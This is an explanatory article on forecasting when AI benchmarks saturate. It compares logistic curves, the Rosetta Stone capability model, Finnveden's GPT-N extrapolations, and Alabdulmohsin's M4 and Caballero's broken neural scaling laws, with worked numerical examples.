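# Do early gains on a benchmark predict when it will saturate?

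## What the question is: benchmark scores between chance and ceiling

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Early language models did little better than guessing on it, later ones improved quickly, and the best now score so close to the top that the test barely separates them. Scores on many other benchmarks have followed the same pattern. Forecasters who want to know when a newer benchmark will reach that last stage have to rely mainly on its early scores. They commonly fit an S-shaped curve to those scores and read off where it flattens. This method assumes that the speed of the first gains helps predict the speed of the last ones, which researchers dispute.

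### The floor, the ceiling and the score between them

Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options per question scores 25% on average, and this chance floor is the effective zero of the scale. Small models can stay near it for a long time. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 50.8% on WinoGrande, a two-option test of commonsense reasoning where chance is 50%, for models trained with 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit of training compute), so the scores could not be used to tell better models from worse ones.

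Researchers compute the floor in more than one way. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, has questions with varying numbers of options and sets the floor at 1/K for a question with K options. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) instead uses the highest accuracy possible from giving the same answer to every question. The two methods give the same floor when each option is correct equally often. But if "yes" is correct for 60 of 100 yes/no questions, random guessing scores 50% on average, while always answering "yes" scores 60%.

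The ceiling is the highest score a system can reach. It is nominally 100%, but a system that answers correctly loses points wherever the answer key is wrong. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found documented quality problems in 40 of 60 language-model benchmarks. These problems also include leaked test data and ambiguous questions, so probably fewer than 40 have faulty keys. Estimating a ceiling from scores alone is hard. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted curves to the record scores on several benchmarks and obtained ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For HumanEval, a programming test, the estimate was 104%, which is impossible. Each of these fits used ten or fewer data points.

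Given a floor and a ceiling, the normalised score is

normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A model that scores 40% on a four-option test with a ceiling of 100% has covered (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20 of the distance from chance to the ceiling. Lowering the ceiling to 94% only raises this to 0.22. The choice of ceiling matters much more near the top, where a raw score of 90% becomes 0.87 with a ceiling of 100% and 0.94 with a ceiling of 94%.

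Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top systems score near its ceiling and differ by no more than measurement noise. If the top systems have similar scores well below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model may still separate the scores. They built an index from the gap between the best and fifth-best models, divided by the standard error of that gap, and rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated.

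That count may include benchmarks that have only stagnated, because the index uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. The index also uses √n in place of the number of questions, n, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. On a test of 10,000 questions, top scores of 90% and 88% give an index of about 0.8 (highly saturated), whereas using the full question count would give almost zero. A fixed score is a cruder measure of saturation but easier to forecast, and Krakauer sets it at 90%.

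### Why scores trace an S

A score that rises from a floor to a ceiling has to level off at both ends, so some kind of S-shaped curve is almost unavoidable. The floor and ceiling do not determine the curve's exact shape, or whether its lower bend mirrors the upper one.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, offer a mechanism. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss L measures how badly it predicts the next one. Suppose that a correct answer takes T tokens and that the model gets each of them right with probability e^(−L). The whole answer then comes out right with probability e^(−LT). Loss in turn falls as a power of training compute C, so that L = A·C^(−α), and substitution gives

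accuracy = exp(−A·T·C^(−α)).

While the loss is high, accuracy stays near zero, and moderate improvements in prediction barely change the score. Once the loss is low, the error rate is roughly LT, so halving the error requires halving the loss. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are widely used estimates of how loss depends on model size and data, each halving requires about 90 times as much compute.

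Each halving takes the same multiple of compute, so it is natural to plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps represent equal factors. The derivation is idealised, because it treats the tokens as independent, lets the loss fall to zero and ignores lucky guesses. It also produces a Gompertz curve, which rises abruptly from the floor and approaches the ceiling slowly, whereas most forecasters fit a symmetric S-curve.

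Benchmark scores can be plotted against training compute or other quantities, such as loss. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) plot scores against the logarithm of pre-training compute and fit an S-curve with an adjustable floor and height. They fit it to the 98th percentile of models at each compute level, so the curve describes what good practice attains and lies well above the average model. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) fits MMLU scores as a sigmoid of loss, estimating each model's loss from its size and training data. If loss is a power law in compute, the logarithm of loss is a linear function of the logarithm of compute, so scores that follow an S-curve in one also follow an S-curve in the other.

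Krakauer uses release dates, which can stand in for the logarithm of effective compute. In the model of Fogelson and colleagues, better hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets each multiply effective compute by a constant factor every year, so equal stretches of time are equal steps on the logarithmic axis. Forecasts in years therefore depend on that growth staying constant. If investment slows, the curve stretches out even though the benchmark hasn't changed. A short record may also show no S-curve. For GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, a straight line did better than either S-curve that Krakauer tried, though only narrowly for GSM8K.

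### The logistic curve and the logit

"Sigmoid" means any S-shaped function, but in this literature it usually means the logistic curve. For a normalised score p and a position x on the horizontal axis,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))).

The midpoint m is the position at which p reaches one half, and changing it shifts the whole curve left or right. The slope k sets how quickly the curve passes from floor to ceiling. Changing k compresses or stretches the curve at both ends at once.

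The logit of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), equals k(x − m), so plotting it against x turns the curve into a straight line. The table gives values for a four-option test with a ceiling of 100% and a slope of 2 per tenfold increase in compute.

| Raw score | Normalised score | Logit | Orders of magnitude from midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.75% | 1% | −4.6 | −2.3 |
| 32.5% | 10% | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| 62.5% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
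| 92.5% | 90% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 99.25% | 99% | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Raising the normalised score from 1% to 10% requires multiplying compute by the same factor as raising it from 90% to 99%. Far below the midpoint, the score grows approximately as e^(k(x − m)), and far above it, the remaining error shrinks approximately as e^(−k(x − m)), with the same k.

Two early scores are then enough for a forecast. Suppose models move from 32.5% to 40% on this kind of test while compute grows by half an order of magnitude. The logit rises from −2.2 to −1.4, a slope of about 1.6 per order of magnitude. A raw score of 92.5% has a logit of 2.2, which the line reaches after another 2.2 orders of magnitude, or roughly 160 times the compute. Apart from the two measured scores, this estimate depends entirely on the logistic form and the assumed ceiling.

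### The exchange between Caballero and Finnveden

On 30 May 2023, Lukas Finnveden published *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, the latest post in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a series begun in 2020 in which he fitted sigmoids to language models' benchmark scores. Ethan Caballero, a machine-learning researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal, objected in a comment (listed under *All of Ethan Caballero's Comments + Replies*) that sigmoids do not accurately extrapolate how neural networks scale. He recommended the function that he, Gupta and colleagues had proposed in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), a chain of power laws, each with its own slope.

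After skimming the paper, Finnveden replied that, to a first approximation, the method amounts to plotting the distance from the maximum score on logarithmic axes, finding the last run of points that lie roughly on a line, and extending that line. He thought his own data looked too noisy for this, and suggested that a practical substitute might be to treat the upper half of the sigmoid as a separate power law and fit it only to scores above about 50%. He added that the claim that broken laws extrapolate better may amount to saying that the speed of improvement near random performance doesn't help predict the speed of convergence to the maximum, which seemed plausible to him.

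This was a tentative concession about Finnveden's own method. He had made others a year earlier in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, where he described the maximum score for each benchmark as a hunch and the choice of sigmoids as weakly motivated. Caballero did not comment on Finnveden's interpretation and referred him to the paper's instructions for fitting. Those instructions allow an analyst to discard the points around an early, sharp break and to choose the cut-off by testing on held-out data. This is consistent with Finnveden's reading but does not establish it as a general rule.

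### Three senses of "linked"

Whether Finnveden's implication is right depends on what it means for the two ends of a curve to be linked. It could mean that a single parameter determines both. This is true by construction of the logistic curve and of the Gompertz curve above, where α governs both the start and the finish even though they are not mirror images. It is not true of a broken power law, because the slope of one segment doesn't constrain the slope of the next.

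Early gains could also predict saturation in the sense that early and late rates correlate across benchmarks, so that the tests where scores rise quickly from chance are also the ones where they approach the ceiling quickly. This correlation doesn't require a single parameter to set both rates. If the late slope were always half the early slope, the correlation would be perfect, but a logistic curve fitted to early scores would always predict saturation too soon.

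For a forecaster, the most important sense of "predict" is that adding early data makes forecasts of scores near the ceiling more accurate. Early data can do this even when no single parameter determines both early and late scores. On a four-option test, for example, the error rate might stay flat at 75% while models guess and then, after a sharp break, fall along a straight line of unknown steepness when plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes. The flat stretch has a slope of zero however steep the later decline is, so the early rate of improvement does not determine the later one. If models stayed at chance up to 10^22 FLOP and one later model, trained with 10^23, has an error rate of 37.5%, that point alone fits a line of any steepness. The early scores rule out the shallower lines, because the decline began no earlier than 10^22 FLOP and the error therefore halved within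 at most one order of magnitude. If the line continues, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP should score at least 81%.

Caballero and colleagues report real cases of this kind, including one from experiments on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Only one of the points they fitted lay beyond the last break. A single point can't determine a slope, yet the extrapolation was accurate, so the earlier points must have contributed. These examples don't show how common such cases are. Caballero and colleagues also warn that points before a sufficiently sharp break are often useless for extrapolation. Caballero added in a forum comment that the location of a wide, gradual break can be predicted, but only with a very large number of training runs.

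Forecasts from early scores can also fail when the curve has a single slope. Suppose scores on a two-option test follow a logistic curve exactly. If chance is rescaled to 0 and a perfect score to 1, a measured 50.8% has a logit of about −4.1. A score one percentage point higher has a logit of −3.3, and a score one point lower is below chance, where the logit is undefined. Noise of that size can hide any trend in the early scores. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which fits sigmoids to pass rates over the course of training, obtained more stable fits after excluding the very early, low-compute points.

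## The view that one slope governs the whole curve

On a logistic curve, a normalised score p takes as much compute to rise from 10% to 20% as from 80% to 90%. The logit, which is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), rises in a straight line on such a curve, and both gains multiply the odds by 2.25, the first from 1/9 to 1/4 and the second from 4 to 9.

A forecaster can therefore use the compute required for the first of these gains, say half an order of magnitude, to estimate the compute required for the rest.

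| Rise in normalised score | Factor by which the odds grow | Orders of magnitude of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| 20% to 50% | 4 | 0.85 |
| 50% to 80% | 4 | 0.85 |
| 80% to 90% | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% to 99% | 11 | 1.5 |

Under the logistic forecast, going from 20% to 90% takes about 2.2 orders of magnitude more compute. A straight line through the first gains would give 3.5, because it misses the acceleration in the middle. The logistic forecast also magnifies any error in the early measurement. If the first climb really took 0.6 orders of magnitude, the rest takes 2.65, nearly three times as much compute as originally forecast.

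All of this follows from the formula. The case for applying the formula to AI systems depends on whether some process makes real curves fit it, and the clearest candidate for such a process comes from board games.

### A constant slope in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play it on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He played the snapshots against one another, 1,024 games per pair, and computed Elo ratings from the results. The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. On his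 scale, a rating of zero means perfect play, which he checked against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

For each board, Jones took the best rating any agent reached at each level of training compute. This frontier is flat at random play, then climbs, then flattens again at perfect play. During the climb, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 Elo points, and the same slope fits all seven boards.

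However, the climb also gets longer as the board grows, so Jones describes the curves as "scaled and shifted" versions of one another. The compute needed for perfect play rises about sevenfold with each step in board size, while the compute at which agents first improve on random play rises more slowly (Jones gives a factor of four, though his fitted coefficients imply about two). By those coefficients, the climb spans about half an order of magnitude of compute on a 3×3 board and about 3.6 orders on a 9×9 board. The start of the 9×9 curve is enough to work out how fast agents improve, but predicting when they will reach perfect play also requires knowing the rating gap between random and perfect play.

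Jones found that results on small boards predict results on large ones well, and that the error shrinks exponentially as the fit includes more small boards. This is useful evidence of regularity, but he had complete curves for the small boards, up to perfect play, while a forecaster with a new benchmark has only the beginning of a curve.

Elo ratings are not benchmark scores, but they are easy to convert into a win rate, which behaves like one. Jones found that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of their games, so doubling the compute roughly doubles the odds. If the odds always equal the ratio of compute, an agent trained with compute C and facing a fixed opponent trained with C₀ has

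win rate = C / (C + C₀).

This is a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of C. Going from 10% to 90% takes 81 times the compute, or 1.9 orders of magnitude.

Jones describes a toy model that gives the same formula. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever draws the highest number wins. He suggests that a Hex agent might likewise have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, though he says the match could be a coincidence. If something like this is right, early and late gains come from the same process, which would explain why one slope describes both.

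In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found scaling similar to Hex's in Connect Four and Pentago. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts, they also noticed that if a rating rises with the logarithm of compute, playing strength γ follows a power law in compute. The Bradley–Terry model defines γ so that a player of strength γ₁ beats one of strength γ₂ with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). If γ grows as any power of compute, the win rate against a fixed opponent is again logistic in the logarithm of compute, and the exponent sets its slope. The power law breaks down close to perfect play, where ratings stop rising.

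### The Rosetta Stone model

A benchmark resembles a crowd of opponents of different strengths more than a single one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, nevertheless describe each benchmark with the same kind of curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here σ is the logistic function, C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is smaller when the benchmark's tasks vary more widely in difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated one C for each of 179 models, and one D and one α for each of 38 benchmarks, from 1,324 scores. They did not use training compute or release dates in the fit. Since the scale has no natural units, they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

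The spread of question difficulty can link the start of the curve to its end. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard responds strongly to changes in capability over a narrow range, while a test with varied questions responds less strongly over a wider range. The easy questions in a varied test start raising scores early and the hard ones delay saturation, so scores rise gradually at both ends. Because the model has only one α per benchmark, it assumes these two effects are equal, even if the hard questions vary more in difficulty than the easy ones.

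Ho and colleagues chose this form mainly for simplicity. They started from the idea that a score rises in a straight line with capability unless the benchmark is too hard or too easy, and used the logistic curve to smooth the corners. The unsmoothed version fitted about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve). Both versions have one slope per benchmark, but they give the forecasts of 3.5 and 2.2 orders of magnitude in the example above. Evidence that a single slope fits well is therefore not enough to choose between them.

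The lower end of the fitted curve is also less informative than it looks. The equation fixes the floor at 0% and the ceiling at 100%, although Ho and colleagues acknowledge that neither always holds. Their scale defines zero difficulty by a score of 50% on WinoGrande, which is what guessing earns on that benchmark. Below that point, the curve continues towards scores lower than guessing would average.

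Epoch AI, a research organisation whose staff led the work, uses the approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets the scale so that the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to its *Methodology*. The *Methodology* also describes a Bayesian fit that estimates the typical size of the slopes using all the benchmarks. This should make the slope estimate for a new benchmark with few scores more stable, by pulling it towards values common on other benchmarks.

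Forecasting with the model requires an estimate of how fast C grows. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the top score on a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 4 would rise from 10% to 20% in about four months and reach 90% about 20 months later.

Such forecasts are least reliable for new, hard benchmarks, where most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, which would make predicted saturation dates too late. A single capability number also does not capture specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may work better where specialisation matters.

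### Finnveden's forecasts from 2020 to 2023

Finnveden had been extrapolating individual benchmarks in this way since 2020. His first data came from the GPT-3 paper, which reported how eight models of different sizes performed on 11 categories of tasks. He normalised the scores in each category, and where the paper gave a human score, he assumed the maximum was about 5% above it. He weighted the categories equally in the average because arithmetic had ten benchmarks, and its sudden improvement would otherwise have dominated.

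Finnveden plotted these scores against the logarithm of each model's loss, then used OpenAI's scaling laws to estimate how much compute a given loss would require. He did not plot them against model size because all eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed for efficient training, so the plot would have understated the benefit of scaling.

Scores in most categories rose in a nearly straight line and at similar rates, which Finnveden attributed partly to researchers choosing tasks of suitable difficulty for the models of the day. The exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling words, where scores stayed flat among the smaller models and then rose fast. He fitted both straight lines and sigmoids, and called the sigmoids more sensible as a "median guess", but he suspected they would level off too early, since the data still looked straight and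 might continue that way to 80% or 90%.

He also warned that noisy data do not show where an S-curve will start to flatten unless many of the points come after the flattening begins. He got around this by fixing the inflection of his sigmoids at 50%, so where they flattened depended on an assumption of symmetry rather than on the data. From these fits he concluded that near-optimal performance would take at least three more orders of magnitude of compute, and that five or six would more likely than not be enough.

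Finnveden later checked newer models against his curves in two posts. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* compared Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from April 2022, with sigmoids fitted only to GPT-3. PaLM's average performance was on the trend. It did better than predicted on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and worse on sentence completion, question answering and Winograd tasks, which ask what a pronoun refers to. Finnveden pointed out that training methods had probably improved in the two years since GPT-3, and allowing for that, he thought PaLM was somewhat below trend.

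In May 2023 Finnveden added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. By then he had switched to the Chinchilla scaling laws, which imply that less compute is needed for the same performance, so high scores moved closer even without new data. PaLM-2 was close to the average trend, although its position on the compute axis relied on leaked figures. For GPT-4, he had results on only four of his more than 20 benchmarks. It beat the forecast on ARC (grade-school science questions), matched it on HellaSwag (everyday events), and fell short on WinoGrande and DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic). Its average was on trend, though he had expected improved algorithms and fine-tuning to push it higher.

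This is a respectable record for such simple curves, but it only weakly supports a link between the first gains and the last. The averages hide misses in both directions, and Finnveden described the GPT-4 comparison as a very noisy extrapolation of four nearly saturated benchmarks. His fits for it included PaLM as well as GPT-3, so the comparison mainly tested whether scores that were already high would keep following the upper part of the curve. By 2025, the top of that curve no longer needed forecasting on WinoGrande, which Ho and colleagues used as an example of a test that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models would both probably ace. They also cite a larger 2024 study by David Owen, who found benchmark performance moderately predictable from training compute.

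### What a forecast from one slope assumes

Such a forecast needs a fixed curve shape, and a single slope parameter does not guarantee the logistic one. If going from 10% to 20% took the same half order of magnitude, reaching 90% would take another 3.8 orders of magnitude on the Gompertz curve that Fogelson and colleagues derived, compared with 2.2 on the logistic curve.

The forecaster must also know the ceiling, which is hard to estimate from early scores. Take a test on which guessing scores nothing, and suppose again that half an order of magnitude of compute raises the score from 10% to 20%. The fitted slope is almost the same whether the ceiling is 100% or 90%, at about 1.6 or 1.7 per order of magnitude. But going from 20% to 85% takes 1.9 more orders of magnitude if the ceiling is 100%, and 2.5 if it is 90%. Finnveden had to guess his ceiling, whereas Jones could verify his by playing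 against a perfect opponent.

A forecast in years also depends on capability growing at a steady rate, but that rate has changed before. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of frontier capability growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. Epoch AI similarly reports that the frontier on the ECI has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

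On the hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 4, someone who extrapolated the earlier pace from a score of 20% would have expected reaching 90% to take 2.5 years. At the later pace it takes 1.3 years, even though early and late gains are perfectly linked in both cases.

A forecast can be made in units of training compute instead of time, but better training methods can still make it wrong. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, though their estimates for different families of models range from no reduction to a factor of 50. At the sixfold rate, one year of better methods would cover about 0.8 of the 2.2 orders of magnitude in the original example with no increase in compute.

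## The view that the start and the end follow separate laws

A model that has just begun to beat guessing and a model that makes only a few mistakes may be improving for different reasons. If so, the pace of early gains is a poor guide to the pace of later ones. Evidence for this view comes mostly from learning curves, which plot a model's error rate against the amount of data it has trained on. Researchers can measure these curves in much more detail than progress on a benchmark because they run the training themselves.

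### Three stages of a learning curve

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, illustrate the typical shape with a problem whose best possible error rate they know. They draw random points on a sphere in 100 dimensions, label each point by which side of a hidden plane it lies on, and flip 20% of the labels at random. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%, and even a perfect classifier has an error rate of 20%.

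They then train a simple classifier on larger and larger samples. With few examples, its error rate stays close to 50%. In a second stage, the error falls quickly, but not yet as a power law. In a third stage, the excess error (the part above 20%) follows a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

The most common formula for extrapolating learning curves is

ε = ε∞ + βx^c,

where ε is the error rate, x is the amount of data, ε∞ is the error that remains with unlimited data, β sets the height of the curve and c is a negative exponent. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues label this formula M2. In the sphere example, M2 extrapolated accurately only after they had removed every point from the first two stages. The early points did harm, because the formula treated them as part of a power law that had not begun.

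There is also a theoretical reason to expect a separate law at the end. Several papers that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues review tie the exponent of the final power law to the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is roughly the number of independent ways the examples vary. The error falls more slowly when the data has more dimensions. This argument does not depend on how long a model stays near chance.

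Even results much better than guessing may leave the final exponent uncertain. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an image model, ViT/B/16, on a large image collection and measured its error on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. They fitted M2 to results from the first 500 million images. Exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fitted those results almost equally well, provided that β and ε∞ changed to compensate. The best fit was −0.24, but −0.40 gave the best predictions for one to two billion images. Halving the excess error takes about 18 times as much data with an exponent of −0.24 and about 6 times as much with −0.40.

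### M4 and the exponent at each end

To use the whole curve, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wanted a formula that starts at the chance level and ends as a power law. They begin with a weighted average of the error from guessing, ε₀, and the final error, ε∞. The weights are γ/(1 + γ) on ε₀ and 1/(1 + γ) on ε∞, where γ falls from infinity towards zero as data accumulate. Setting γ = βx^c and rearranging gives

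(ε − ε∞) / (ε₀ − ε) = βx^c.

The numerator is the error that remains to be removed, and the denominator is the progress since guessing. In terms of the normalised score p, the left-hand side is proportional to nothing more complicated than (1 − p)/p; in fact it equals it. Taking logarithms gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = |c| ln x − ln β,

which is the logistic curve, with slope |c| on a logarithmic axis.

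Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then add a parameter α, so that the formula can also reproduce M2 (when α = 0). The result is M4:

(ε − ε∞) / (ε₀ − ε)^α = βx^c.

Near chance, nearly all the removable error remains, so the numerator barely changes. This means (ε₀ − ε)^α must grow in proportion to x^|c|, so the gain over guessing, ε₀ − ε, grows as x^(|c|/α). Near the ceiling, the denominator barely changes, so the removable error, ε − ε∞, shrinks as x^c.

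The start and end of the curve share an exponent only when α = 1. If the first gains grow as x^0.6, the remaining error might later shrink as x^−0.3 (α = 0.5) or as x^−1.2 (α = 2).

The effect on a forecast is large. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half an order of magnitude of compute raises the normalised score from 10% to 20%. The table shows how many more orders of magnitude of compute M4 then requires.

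| α | From 20% to 90% | From 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 (logistic) | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The first and last rows have identical early gains, but going from 20% to 90% takes about 1,100 times the compute in the first row and about 50 times in the last.

M4 still connects the two ends in one way. If a forecaster extends the early power law forward to a normalised score of 100%, and the late power law backward to a remaining error of 100%, they reach those values at the same x. Precise measurements near chance would therefore help locate the final decline in error, but would not show how steep it will be.

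### What happens without α

M4 with α = 1 is the logistic curve, so comparing M4 with and without α tests the one-slope view directly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran this test on six image models: two residual networks (BiT), two MLP mixers (MiX) and two vision transformers (ViT). The models trained on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million images, and then classified ImageNet pictures after seeing ten labelled examples of each class. The researchers fitted both versions to the lower half of each data range and predicted the upper half.

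They measured accuracy by log error, the root mean squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual error rates. A log error of 0.01 means that predictions typically miss by about 1% of the actual error rate.

| Model | Log error without α | Log error with α |
|---|---|---|
| BiT/101/3 | 0.051 | 0.017 |
| BiT/50/1 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| MiX/B/16 | 0.046 | 0.013 |
| MiX/L/16 | 0.044 | 0.010 |
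| ViT/B/16 | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| ViT/S/16 | 0.051 | 0.031 |

The version with α had smaller errors in all six cases, usually by a factor of three or more. The logistic version's misses were still modest. If the actual error rate is 40%, a log error of 0.051 is a miss of about two percentage points. But these predictions extended only twice as far as the fitted data, and a wrong slope causes larger misses further out.

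The result is clearer evidence against the logistic curve than against any link between the start and the end. It shows that α = 1 is a poor choice for these six curves, but if α were 2 on every curve, the early exponent would still determine the late one. Showing that the start and the end are unrelated would require evidence that α varies unpredictably between benchmarks.

The size of the advantage also depends on details of the fitting. Caballero and colleagues later obtained M4's results on the same tasks from Alabdulmohsin's team, and the numbers had changed. The log error was 0.007 instead of 0.031 for ViT/S/16, and 0.031 instead of 0.017 for BiT/101/3. All six later values are still below those in the column without α.

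### Broken neural scaling laws

M4 allows one exponent at each end. The formula that Caballero and colleagues proposed allows any number of power-law segments in a row:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ).

The symbol ∏ means that the bracketed terms for all the breaks, from i = 1 to i = n, are multiplied together.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | the measure of performance, such as an error rate |
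| x | the quantity that grows, such as data, model size or compute |
| a | the value that y approaches as x grows without limit |
| b | the height of the first segment |
| c₀ | the steepness of the first segment on logarithmic axes |
| n | the number of breaks, which separate n + 1 segments |
| dᵢ | the position of break i |
| cᵢ | the change in steepness at break i |
| fᵢ | the width of break i; small values make it sharp |

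Some curves begin with a flat stretch of random guessing. For these, Caballero and colleagues set c₀ to zero and b to the chance error minus a. With a single break at d, the formula becomes

y = a + (ε₀ − a)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−cf).

The gain over guessing grows as x^(1/f) well below the break, and the remaining error shrinks as x^(−c) well above it. The width of the break sets the early rate and the change in slope sets the late one, so the formula allows the two rates to vary independently.

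If f equals 1/c, the last exponent becomes −1 and the expression reduces to the logistic curve. The sigmoids Finnveden fitted are therefore a special case of the function Caballero recommended to him. The disagreement is about whether real curves stay near that special case.

Caballero and colleagues compared their broken law with M4 and three simpler formulas: a plain power law (M1), M2, and a power law that levels off in a slightly different way (M3). They used learning curves released by Alabdulmohsin's team. The broken law gave the best extrapolation on 50 of 72 image-classification tasks (69%), and M4 came second with 10. On language tasks, the broken law was best on 15 of 20 (75%), and no other formula was best on more than two.

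Half of those 20 language curves track cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than benchmark scores. The other ten come from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. The broken law did best of the five formulas on seven of those ten. Its most conspicuous failure was on unit conversion with one worked example in the prompt, where its log error of 0.0107 was the worst of the five and seven times M3's 0.0015. With two worked examples, it was narrowly the best.

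A reversal like that is probably due more to noise than to the shape of the curve, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues describe their BIG-Bench curves as noisier than the others. The failure is also small, at about 1% of the error rate. Some misses on images were much larger. For the bigger MLP mixer on Caltech101, a set of pictures in 101 categories, the broken law's log error was 0.21 with ten labelled examples per class, compared with 0.13 for a plain power law.

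### Four-digit addition

An experiment on addition is the clearest case of early results failing to reveal later ones. Caballero and colleagues trained a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to add four-digit numbers. They varied the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008 and averaged more than 1,000 training runs for each number, which removed most of the random variation.

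The curve has a sharp break at about 415 training examples, after which the error falls much more steeply. Caballero and colleagues could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included some results from training sets of at least 720 examples, where the steep decline was already well under way.

More training runs might have revealed the decline sooner. To find out how much sooner, the researchers treated their fitted curve as the truth and generated noise-free points from it, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs. The extrapolation still failed unless some points came from training sets of at least 415 examples, almost exactly where the break occurs. Better measurement can therefore move the earliest possible forecast back towards the break, but even in this ideal case not much before it.

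The one-break formula shows why. Below the break, the gain is proportional to (x/d)^(1/f). For a model trained on half the data needed to reach the break, this factor is 0.25 if the break is wide (f = 0.5), which is large enough to measure. If the break is sharp (f = 0.05), the factor is about one in a million, so the formula still contains information about the coming decline, but it is far too faint for a real experiment to detect.

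Caballero and colleagues infer that a sharp break limits how early anyone can forecast a curve, and that no current method can extrapolate past a further sharp break well beyond the data. They also warn, based on the same experiment, that points before a sharp break are often useless.

Addition is close to a worst case because all the problems are of one kind and a single small network learns them from scratch. On a benchmark that mixes many skills, the average score could rise smoothly even if each skill has a sharp break, as long as the breaks occur at different scales.

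### From learning curves to benchmark forecasts

Most of this evidence comes from training one model design with one recipe on increasing amounts of data. A benchmark's record of scores combines models that differ in size, data and method, so a formula that fits the first kind of curve may not fit the second. Caballero and colleagues partly address this by fitting curves against other quantities, including training compute. For vision transformers trained to make the best use of each compute budget, the broken law's log error on ImageNet with ten examples per class was 0.009, against 0.015 for M3, but the reported margins of error, 0.005 and 0.007, overlap. When the models were fine-tuned on ImageNet instead, the two formulas had nearly equal errors.

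They also extrapolated the Connect Four results of Neumann and Gros, which are part of the evidence for a constant slope. A good fit to those results does not show which view is right, because the broken law can also reproduce simpler curves.

Another weakness is that M4's tests extrapolate to at most twice the data, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, whereas the forecast from 20% to 90% in the example above needs about two orders of magnitude. Caballero and colleagues report longer extrapolations, including one over a factor of more than 100,000. They also used the GPT-3 results that Finnveden started with, fitting the seven smaller models and predicting the largest, which was more than ten times the size of the next. But they present these GPT-3 results as examples of tasks on which seven points are enough. On many other tasks, they say, results vary so much between training runs that an accurate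 forecast would need considerably more points.

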